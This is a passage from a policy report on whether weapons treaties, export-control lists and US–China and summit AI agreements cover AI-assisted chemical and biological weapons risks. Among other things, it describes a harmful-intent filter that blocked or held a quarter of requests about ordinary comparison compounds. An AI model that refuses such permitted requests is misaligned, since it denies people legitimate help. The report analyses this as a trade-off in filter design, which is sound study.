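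| Novichok agents | Attack in Salisbury, 4 March 2018 | CWC members, 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 27 months |
| Peptide machines | First US request for comments, September 2022 | Australia Group, 2024 | 23 December 2024 in the US | 27 months |
| Overlooked chemical | Australia Group lists related chemicals but not this one, February 2020 | Australia Group, 2023 | 23 December 2024 in the US | 58 months |

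The Novichok figure understates the delay because it counts from the attack. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* explains that the Soviet Union developed these agents during the Cold War, years before the CWC entered into force in 1997. In March 2018, someone used one in Salisbury, England, to poison the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter. ChemistryViews reports that both barely survived. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding the agents to Schedule 1. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, objected until the other members accepted a Russian proposal to add further chemicals.

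These were the first chemicals that members had ever added to the schedules, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list*. The decision took effect 180 days after formal notification, as the convention requires. The OPCW used that time to explain to governments what they would have to declare and which inspections would follow (OPCW, 2020).

The American delay had less to do with diplomacy than with combining updates. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put decisions from four Australia Group meetings, held in 2023 and 2024, into one rule. US law exempts changes that the group has agreed from the usual public consultation, so BIS could have acted on the 2023 decisions sooner. It did consult on the peptide machines, but received five comments on its first notice and none on its second. More frequent updates would shorten the wait in the United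 States, although all the group's members would still have to agree on each change first.

Even a much faster committee could not list tens of thousands of molecules one by one. Governments already partly avoid this by listing whole families of chemicals with a shared structure, as they did with the Novichok agents. But someone has to recognise a family before governments can list it. The OPCW's advisers suggest that the organisation itself use AI to search for dangerous chemicals related to known agents, which could give governments a head start. The search would also produce a catalogue of possible weapons that the OPCW would have to keep secret.

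### Does the ban on hostile purposes fill the gap?

The general-purpose criterion makes the treaty bans much harder to escape than the lists. The Salisbury attack violated the CWC even though no schedule named the agent, according to Chemistry World. Listing the agent later gave the OPCW the right to monitor legitimate stocks and purchases of its ingredients. The ban would also cover an unlisted toxin designed by AI, but inspectors would have no routine way of noticing it.

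The criterion also gives AI developers no clear line on which to build a filter. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows that software can still apply a purpose test. Its chemical filter flags conversations that connect toxic chemicals with hostile use, and passes those that are clearly about purposes the CWC permits, such as medicine or industry. It also flags practical guidance on chemical attacks, even if the user presents the request as research or fiction.

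That last rule makes the filter usable because it depends on what the answer contains, not on what the user wants. But the instructions leave unclear how to treat a question about a toxic chemical that mentions no hostile use but is not "clearly" for a permitted purpose. Blum's question about spraying farmland is close to this. The objection is right that the treaty's test does not give developers a precise boundary, though it gives them a principle for deciding easy cases.

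A more practical approach is to look at what the user wants to do. The filter that Shao and colleagues built lets people ask what a compound is or how to protect themselves from it, but checks requests to make or obtain it. In a test based partly on a US register of controlled substances, the filter blocked 94% of requests to make or obtain risky compounds and held the rest for review. It allowed 98% of requests for information or safety advice. However, it also blocked or held a quarter of requests to make or obtain the ordinary compounds used for comparison. These results are weak evidence of how the filter would handle compounds that aren't on any register, because it would have to rely on its own predictions for them.

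Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary between dangerous and acceptable biology as "a gradient, not a solid line". If so, developers need more options than answering or refusing, and the graded identity checks in NIST's draft guidelines are one way to provide them.

### Do catch-all controls help?

Catch-all controls cover unlisted exports, so in principle a newly designed toxin, or unpublished instructions for making it, could need a licence. But they apply only if the government has warned the exporter or the exporter knows of a weapons purpose, and a government cannot warn exporters about a molecule it has never heard of. They also do not cover purchases within one country. Catch-all controls are most useful when the customer is already under suspicion, because officials can then stop a sale without first working out what the customer has designed.

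### Can governments list functions instead of names?

A list could cover new agents by describing harmful effects, such as damaging nerves or helping a virus spread. Governments have already moved some way towards this. The Australia Group's pathogen lists cover certain genes from listed agents even when another organism carries them. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ASPR, the US health department's biodefence office, also acknowledges concerns about DNA sequences that are not unique to listed agents.

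Able and colleagues want DNA suppliers to add software that predicts whether a sequence could have a harmful function, even if it doesn't resemble a known agent. They would start with toxins, which they consider the easiest case. Suppliers would also keep comparing sequences with known agents, which makes sense because that check is good at finding them. But the field still lacks standard definitions of the functions that should cause concern, ways to test the software, and enough laboratory data on hazardous functions.

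Bloomfield and colleagues apply a similar idea to the data used to train biology models. They propose five levels, based on what a model could learn from the data. Most biological data would stay at the lowest level, with no restrictions. The highest level would cover data that could teach a model how to make a virus with pandemic potential more dangerous than its natural form. They would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, so that scientists could share it quickly.

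Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need specific data to acquire specific dangerous abilities. Models trained without virus data performed worse, which supports this assumption, but they accept that they would have to revise the levels if models learned the same abilities from more general data. They also want officials to turn the broad categories into narrow technical definitions that researchers can apply consistently. Those definitions would be a kind of list that officials would need to keep up to date.

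Rules based on harmful functions are better suited to DNA screening than to criminal law. A DNA supplier can send an uncertain order to an expert, and a mistake only delays the order. A prosecutor has to show that the accused broke a rule they could have understood beforehand, which is difficult if the rule depends on a computer's prediction about a new protein. The Georgia judge already read the law strictly when dismissing a ricin charge because of an outdated list. Lawmakers who want to make DNA screening compulsory, as the proposed EU Biotech Act would, could therefore require suppliers to check for harmful functions while keeping criminal penalties for named agents and proven hostile purposes.

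## How far do the US, the EU and China agree inside the weapons treaties?

Governments have to agree before a control list can be extended or a treaty interpreted in a new way. The United States, the EU's member states and China all accept that nobody may make chemical or biological weapons, that nuclear weapons should not spread to more countries, and that terrorists should get none of the three. They disagree about enforcement, including which exports a government may refuse, who is breaking the rules and how to check. These disputes began long before chatbots, and they now slow the response to AI by the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

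The UN General Assembly's votes in late 2024 show where the US, the EU and China stop agreeing. The results below come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

| Text | Result in the General Assembly |
|---|---|
| Resolution on the BWC | Adopted without a vote |
| Resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | Adopted without a vote |
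| China's resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology | 105 for, 53 against, 24 abstentions |
| The paragraph in it that criticises export restrictions | 92 for, 54 against, 21 abstentions |
| The paragraph in it on further talks and possible guiding principles | 96 for, 54 against, 16 abstentions |

A resolution passes without a vote when no government asks for one. Agreeing in this way doesn't commit any government to spend money or admit an inspector. But governments that accuse each other of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention still let the resolution supporting it pass.

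### Export controls and the right to peaceful trade

China has brought its resolution on peaceful uses to the UN General Assembly four times since 2021. The first three versions received 78, 94 and then 105 votes in favour, according to SIPRI (2024). The United States has opposed it since the first version, as Huang reported in the South China Morning Post. Brockmann found that all 42 states in the Australia Group voted against the first three versions or abstained. Since every EU member belongs to the group, no EU state voted in favour of those versions.

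China bases its case on Article X of the BWC, which promises peaceful exchange. In its UN General Assembly resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), China called export restrictions on developing countries "undue and increasing" and favoured universal agreements over arrangements among suppliers. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) describes the aim as advancing nonproliferation and peaceful uses together, with a stronger role for the UN.

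This argument is easy to make against the Australia Group because the group chooses its own members and deliberates in secret. Its lists also affect countries that had no say in them, since many governments outside the group copy its lists or the EU's. To join, a country must make, export or tranship controlled goods, so one that only buys fermenters cannot help decide which of them need a licence. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007.

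The group's members reply that they are carrying out the treaties. Their guidelines cite Article III of the BWC and Article I of the CWC, and the members promise not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons or terrorism. The group also offers to help other countries write export laws, which it counts as cooperation under Article X of the BWC. SIPRI adds that none of the three treaties obliges a party to hand over any particular technology.

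Some Western governments argue that there is no evidence that export controls measurably harm poorer countries' development. They cite studies in which countries that adopted export controls also traded more in advanced goods. These studies are weak support, because a country that trades a lot in such goods has more reason to adopt controls. SIPRI found that sanctions often obstruct technology transfers more than export controls do, and that the UN debate has done little to establish what is blocking those transfers.

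The two sides are closer on principle than the votes suggest. In the preamble to Resolution 1540, the Security Council affirmed that nonproliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, and that peaceful use should not be a cover for proliferation (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). China voted for that text in 2004, and its own resolution repeats the sentence with small changes. But in the same preamble the Council also welcomed the efforts of "multilateral arrangements which contribute to non-proliferation", which presumably include the Australia Group. The two sides disagree mainly about who decides when a restriction is undue. At present each exporting government decides for itself, and the BWC has no body that could overrule it.

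Many governments also suspect that China's main concern is US controls on advanced semiconductors, which the Australia Group has nothing to do with. SIPRI reports that they see the resolutions as an attempt to discredit those controls. The 2024 version supports this view because it added a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" and attempts to impose them through nonproliferation arrangements. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, was more direct when the General Assembly adopted the fourth version in December 2026. According to Xinhua, he linked the resolution to the rapid development of AI and a widening technology gap between rich and poor countries, and criticised the building of a technological "iron curtain".

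China's complaint is stronger against the chip controls than against the Australia Group, because the group's guidelines are about weapons and terrorism, while the US rule on remote access to chips does not require any link to a weapon. By presenting both complaints as being about peaceful uses, China can draw on developing countries' decades-old grievances about sanctions and licences.

The resolutions have changed little in practice so far. Kazakhstan voted for the first three versions even though it has promised to follow the Australia Group's guidelines. Brazil switched to voting in favour in 2024, when it was the outgoing chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China has kept working in that group throughout. China has also softened its 2022 demand that supplier groups be "open to participation by all states", and in the 2024 text it asks only that they be inclusive "in line with their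 respective mandates". SIPRI worries that, in the longer term, countries that now copy the groups' lists might stop doing so if they come to see them as a Western tool.

### Accusations about compliance

The US State Department reports each year on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. In its 2024 report, it said it did not have enough information to determine whether China had eliminated a biological weapons programme that, in the US view, began in the 1950s and lasted until at least the late 1980s. China denies ever having had such a programme. The department was also concerned about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes.

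The State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes today, but reported only concerns about China. Those concerns are hard to resolve because the Biological Weapons Convention permits research for protection. An army that studies a toxin to develop an antidote learns much of what it would need to use the toxin as a weapon, so the same published paper can be consistent with either defensive or offensive work.

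China has responded with accusations about American laboratories. Its foreign ministry has repeatedly called on the United States to open Fort Detrick, the US Army's biodefence centre in Maryland, and to account for the laboratories it supports abroad. In 2022 China backed Russia's claim that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The US government replied that it was helping Ukrainian public health laboratories to detect diseases and store pathogens safely. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

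Russia then used the BWC's complaint procedure for the first time and asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. In November 2022, only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members, including Ireland, abstained. The proposal had too few votes to pass even without the three vetoes.

Neither the United States nor China has published proof that the other has a biological weapons programme. The evidence for Russia's claim about Ukraine was so thin that ten countries without a veto declined to support even an inquiry. The concerns about China in the yearly American report are more modest and rest partly on classified information, so outsiders cannot judge them well. The EU has no equivalent report.

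AI will probably make such accusations harder to settle. A military institute might use a model to design new toxins and say it wants to prepare antidotes. Until somebody makes one of the toxins, there is nothing in a freezer or fermenter for an inspector to find.

### Why the BWC has no inspectors

Parties to the BWC spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to strengthen the convention. Much like the CWC, it would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and an international organisation would have visited some of them and investigated suspected breaches. In July 2001, the Bush administration rejected both the draft and the whole approach. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

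The United States argued that inspections suited to missiles or chemical plants do not work for biology. A government can grow a dangerous bacterium in a small room with ordinary equipment and destroy it before anyone arrives. Inspectors would therefore miss cheating while exposing the trade secrets of honest drug companies and the details of biodefence work. Brockmann notes that the Australia Group had also become a major point of contention in the talks, and US officials feared that the protocol would weaken its export controls.

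European governments supported the protocol and still want some form of verification. China also calls for a legally binding protocol and blames the United States for the lack of one. But during the negotiations China favoured tighter limits on inspections than most European countries did, so it is uncertain how much access it would accept today.

The American objection that inspections cannot prove compliance is convincing, because no inspector can certify that a country has no hidden laboratory. It is less convincing as a reason to have no inspection system at all. Inspectors with a right to visit Fort Detrick or a Chinese military institute could have asked for records and compared them with the equipment there. This would not have settled the accusations, but it would have given the two governments evidence to discuss in addition to each other's press statements.

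### The working group that began in 2022

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up the working group that must report to the next review conference. The group covers seven topics, including compliance, national laws, scientific developments and cooperation under Article X. The 2022 review conference also proposed two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and one to promote cooperation. It made both depend on further work by the group, according to CBW Events (2026), which publishes reports on the convention's meetings.

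Developing countries have long wanted more help with peaceful biology, while Western governments are keener on scientific advice. Combining the two mechanisms offers each side something it wants, but the group must adopt its conclusions by consensus, so a dispute over one mechanism can delay the other.

The group had a draft final report in December 2025 and was still negotiating it in August 2026. By then diplomats were marking passages yellow when they had agreed on them informally and green when they had agreed in a formal meeting. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) reports that they had trouble turning yellow text green on the session's first day. Much of the week's work then moved to small groups behind closed doors. The session ended with a short procedural report, and the draft reached its seventh revision a few days later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and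 some reflections* (2026).

Delegations made the most visible progress on the science mechanism. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they moved closer to agreement on its schedule, on yearly reports to the parties and on periodic summaries for review conferences. They remained divided over transfer controls. Some wanted easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to preserve each government's right to refuse risky transfers. This repeats the dispute over the Australia Group, and it is now an obstacle to creating the convention's first permanent source of scientific advice on AI.

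The group's last planned session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. He warned that AI and other advances were making the destructive side of biology "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also said the convention lacks a permanent scientific body, a mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance.

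Even if the group succeeds, the review conference in 2027 would still have to adopt its recommendations. The science mechanism could then give diplomats a shared account of what AI models can do in biology. It would only advise, so it could not decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as assistance or require a government to regulate a developer.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the protocol talks. The Kremlin welcomed the idea. Trump did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

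The proposal has had little visible effect on the negotiations. More than a year later, the working group was still discussing how to strengthen compliance and verification, and it was closest to agreement on the mechanism for scientific advice.

An AI system could help with some parts of verification. It could compare a country's annual declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and point out undeclared laboratories far faster than a human team could. But many parties do not file their annual declarations, so the system would have no declarations from them to check. It would also face the problem that the Bush administration raised in 2001, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike in all of these records.

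False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose the system examined 10,000 laboratories, ten of them secretly working on weapons. If it caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others, it would make about 500 false accusations along with the nine correct ones. Somebody would have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which accusations were correct, and the BWC has no inspectors to send. Neither China nor the United States is likely to trust the other's model to judge its military laboratories. An AI system could therefore make inspectors more efficient, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

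### The OPCW, the Australia Group and the 1540 Committee

The OPCW has moved faster on AI than the BWC's parties, mainly because it already had a staff, a budget and a board of scientific advisers. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, and its advisers then formed a temporary working group on the subject. Their 2026 report covers both the misuse of AI and the OPCW's own use of it. The BWC has no body that could write such a report, and its parties have spent about four years negotiating over whether to create one.

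The OPCW's experts advise the organisation and do not speak for their governments, so their report does not show that the United States, the EU's members and China agree on its recommendations, which the CWC's parties would have to take up. Still, all three can work from the same technical findings, something they cannot yet do under the BWC.

The Australia Group has a standing meeting of technical experts on new technologies, but keeps the substance of its discussions confidential. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), an opinion article from an Australian policy institute, reports that the group has already discussed the dual-use risks of AI. None of the group's five lists has an entry for general-purpose models. Brockmann warns that governments may take AI to smaller coalitions or regulate it alone, which would leave the group with fewer experts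 and less influence.

The Security Council's follow-up resolutions to Resolution 1540 address related risks but do not mention AI. In Resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council noted that terrorists might exploit rapid advances in science and technology, and encouraged states to control intangible transfers and access to information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction. A detailed answer from a chatbot could easily be such information. But "encourages" is weaker than even the "calls upon" that Resolution 1540 uses for control lists. When the Council extended the 1540 Committee's mandate in 2022, it did not give the committee a specific task on AI.

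### Proposals for bringing AI into these regimes

The most ambitious proposal, from NTI's 2025 paper on redefining biological weapons, is to change the BWC itself. But an amendment would bind only the countries that accept it. If the United States accepted it and China did not, the two would be working from different definitions and would agree on less than they do now.

A declaration at a review conference would avoid that problem because it applies to the treaty as it stands. The 2026 paper on synthetic nucleic acids proposes one for DNA screening, and the parties could adopt similar wording for safety checks on AI models. Some developing countries might object that American and Chinese companies would then have the convention's approval to decide which foreign scientists may use the best biology tools. The objection is serious because a company's refusal can hinder peaceful research as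 much as a customs office's. The parties could respond by pairing the checks with a promise of access for recognised laboratories, which would fit the bargain between the working group's two mechanisms.

The Strategist's article recommends that the Australia Group give priority to AI. The group's members are fairly like-minded, and its lists quickly influence the laws of countries outside it. But China, one of the two leading developers of advanced models, neither belongs to the group nor accepts its authority. A new entry for biological design tools would not bind Chinese developers, and China could cite it at the UN as another undue restriction. Sun Chenghao's proposal to bring highly capable models into multilateral export controls has the same difficulty, unless China joins a group that adopts such controls or adds matching ones to its own list.

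Brockmann suggests a smaller change, in which the group would explain the limits of lists and publish more guidance on using catch-all controls for transfers of know-how. Any country, including China, could use this guidance. But catch-all controls would rarely apply to an AI company, because it seldom has grounds to suspect a particular user.

The OPCW would not need a mandate over AI companies to give them the list of warning signs its advisers propose. The main risk is that an attacker could use a published list to learn which questions to avoid. The OPCW could share the details only with vetted companies, but it would then have to decide which American, European and Chinese developers to trust. It also could not reach people who run open-weight models at home.

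The 1540 Committee could also ask governments to include AI safeguards in the reports they already send it, which would require no new treaty language. This would cover every UN member and avoid the quarrel over the Australia Group's membership. But few AI models fall within the resolution's definition of "related materials", so a government could reasonably decline to report on its AI companies on the grounds that the resolution does not require it.

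## Do AI-specific agreements give the three more common ground than the treaties?

Since 2023, governments have also negotiated statements about AI itself, at summits, at the UN and in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. These talks avoid the BWC's old disputes over export licences and inspectors, and some of them deal with subjects the treaties leave out, such as testing a model before release. They have produced little on weapons so far. The texts that the United States, the EU and China have all signed do not mention chemical or biological weapons, and China did not sign the one summit text that discusses them in any detail. The three have agreed on far more in the treaties, but the treaties give AI developers almost no guidance.

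### What the summits and the UN produced

At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They expressed particular concern about what the most capable models could do in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said developers had a special responsibility to make these models safe, including by testing them. The concern about biotechnology could cover laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so signing did not commit anyone to a position on weapons. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies backed testing models for national security dangers before release. The group included the United States and the EU but not China.

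Ministers went much further in Seoul in May 2024, recognising that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also stressed the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540. Their statement connects AI with weapons law more clearly than any other summit text, the US guidelines, the EU's Code of Practice or China's framework. China attended the meeting but did not sign the statement.

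The Seoul ministers hoped to identify, before the next summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained none. It dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and the environment, and the United States refused to sign it. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration about sharing AI's benefits, which also covered voluntary cooperation on security and trust.

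In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments on AI. Both are limited to non-military matters, which would exclude a defence ministry's nerve agent programme but probably not a terrorist's use of a commercial chatbot. The panel summarises research and does not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members, so its findings may have little influence in Washington.

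| Text | United States | EU | China | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not named, but biotechnology is a concern |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Named, with the two conventions and Resolution 1540 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed | Signed | Not named |
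| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not named |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Accepted the resolution, later opposed the panel's members | Member states support both | Supports both | Not named |

The content of the Seoul text does not readily explain China's absence from it. China is a party to both conventions, and its own AI framework warns that terrorists could learn from a model how to make these weapons. The Chinese government may have objected to other parts of the statement, or to joining a text that the United States and its allies had largely shaped. There is a similar split in the technical work. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret that the international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 without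 China.

In Seoul, sixteen AI developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu thus made a commitment about releasing models, which the Chinese government has never done with another government. But each company sets its own level, and nobody can enforce the promise.

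### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The EU took no part. These talks began after Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that Beijing feared being left exposed to cyber tools that only American firms had. That fear gives China a reason to support an understanding on misuse, but it concerns hacking more than weapons.

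The May proposal sounded closest to nonproliferation. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the protocol should ensure such actors "don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander). Taken literally, this goes beyond Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons from non-state actors, but not every tool that might help them. It would also rule out publishing model weights. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments on AI.

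In September, Xi suggested that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and called for humans to keep control of it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The presidents agreed to create a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements on this, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the leaders had agreed to prevent misuse together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The American passage on the dialogue commits the two sides only to "exchange views".

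Neither passage names chemical or biological weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an AP story, reports that both governments said Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. The United States also welcomed new Chinese export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl. The two governments could therefore agree on Iran's nuclear ambitions and on dangerous chemicals at the same summit without connecting either to AI.

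It is unclear which incidents the incident channel is meant to cover. They would presumably include the theft of a model or an AI agent breaking into a power grid, and perhaps a chatbot giving someone a working recipe for a nerve agent. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

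Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

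The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention military decisions or chemical or biological weapons. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

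Even a detailed version of that understanding would do little to limit proliferation, because it concerns who decides to use force, not which weapons an army may have. For example, an army would comply with the understanding but violate the CWC if a general personally approved each of its attacks with a nerve agent designed by an AI model.

### The two kinds of agreement compared

| Test | Weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 | AI summit declarations | US–China understandings of 2026 |
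|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | The United States, China, every EU member state and nearly all other countries | It varies. All three signed at Bletchley and New Delhi | The United States and China |
| Is it legally binding? | Yes | No | Neither government has published a binding text |
| Does it define the forbidden act? | Yes for chemical and biological weapons. The NPT does not define a nuclear weapon | No. The Seoul statement describes the danger but forbids nothing | No. "Misuse and abuse" has no public definition |
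| Does it reach private developers? | Yes, through national laws against making these weapons or knowingly helping | Only through companies' voluntary promises | Neither government has announced any duty for companies |
| Does anyone check compliance? | The OPCW and the IAEA inspect. A UN committee collects reports on Resolution 1540. The BWC has nobody | No | No |
| Does it contain anything specific about models? | No | Yes: testing, and the plan for risk thresholds | Yes: an incident channel, and an expected exchange of testing methods |

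The treaties do better on the first five tests, though the BWC fails the fifth. The AI agreements do better only on the last test, which matters most to a developer preparing to release a model.

### The case for building on the treaties

The United States, the EU's member states and China already agree on what counts as a chemical or biological weapon because the treaties use the general-purpose criterion. AI diplomacy has no equivalent definition of "misuse". The word might mean a bioweapon to an American official, a deepfake to a European one and banned political content to a Chinese regulator, so all three could sign a promise to prevent misuse without agreeing on what it covers.

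Resolution 1540 also covers countries that the US–China talks leave out. If a laboratory in South Korea or the United Arab Emirates published the most capable biology model, an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not apply to it, but the resolution would still bind the laboratory's government.

The treaties also provide procedures for resolving doubts about compliance and considering new rules. Under Article IX of the CWC, a country asked to clear up doubts about its compliance must answer within ten days. The AI incident channel has no public deadline. The mandate of the BWC's working group, quoted in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024), allows it to consider "possible legally binding measures". None of the AI summits had comparable authority, and the UN's AI panel may only advise.

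Treaties also tend to survive changes of government. In its first month, the Trump administration revoked Biden's order on AI and refused to sign the Paris statement, but the United States remained a party to both conventions and the NPT. A new president can ignore a declaration from an AI summit without having to withdraw from anything.

### The case against

*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, a paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that the treaties were designed for a time when governments grew pathogens in secure facilities for battlefield use. Universities, start-ups and contract laboratories can now do much of the relevant science. INSS doesn't regard the treaties as obsolete, and Resolution 1540 already extends the law to private actors. The objection still holds for AI, because even that resolution was written for people who want a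 weapon, not for a company that wants to sell a useful model and may accidentally help such a person.

The treaties contain no rules on testing, safeguards or release for AI models. An American developer could spend months testing a model's knowledge of toxins while a Chinese competitor tested nothing, and both could comply fully with every weapons law. If both models were equally dangerous, a terrorist would use the untested one. The main purpose of an international agreement on AI would be to prevent this, because the three governments' shared hostility to biological weapons is not enough to prevent it.

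Any new step within the BWC would also need consensus, so a government with a grievance about sanctions could block a declaration on AI even if the United States, the EU and China all wanted it. An agreement between two presidents doesn't need other governments' consent.

The bilateral talks have disputes of their own, which limits this last advantage. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent praised the agreement on human control but also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks. Tariffs are still unsettled, and the presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too.

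### James Lewis's doubts about a new agreement

James Lewis thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are unrealistic. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) writes that such an agreement would require governments to see the same threat, agree that it needs action, and keep the number of participants small.

Lewis compares AI agreements to nuclear arms control. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, and they learned from the Cuban Missile Crisis how easily another world war could start. AI has produced no comparable shock. Lewis also suspects that China might enter negotiations to slow the United States down. He recalls that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A limit on AI that applied only above a very large amount of training compute could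 be just as selective, since it might affect American companies and few others.

Verification is also difficult because breweries and medicine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons plants. Lewis cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but US officials had alleged a link to VX, a chemical nerve agent. The example still shows that remote evidence can badly mislead a government.

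Lewis wrote in August that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, but the following month the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. This suggests that his second condition is more likely to be met than he thought, though it doesn't refute him, since agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to limits.

Lewis is less convincing about the threat. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 and Japan's plague attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War. These attacks may give leaders in Washington and Beijing more reason to see a common threat than he implies.

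His condition about numbers suits a small group better than the treaties, which have nearly 200 parties. But he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to join the group. He also thinks managing AI risk means asking what else existing agreements such as the BWC need, which assumes that the BWC stays in place.

### The Brookings case for a modest exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander avoid most of Lewis's objections by asking for much less. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share how they test models and reduce risks. Their short list of subjects includes AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions, so there would be no limits to cheat on or verify.

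MacCarthy and Schonander distinguish this from two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wants the governments to define red lines on subjects such as biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals need more trust than the two countries have in each other. Their own model is the 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured that policy for its own reasons, and they negotiated only how and when to announce it.

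American and Chinese officials tried a modest exchange on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it failed. The United States sent technical experts, China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander propose sending both kinds of official and keeping export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

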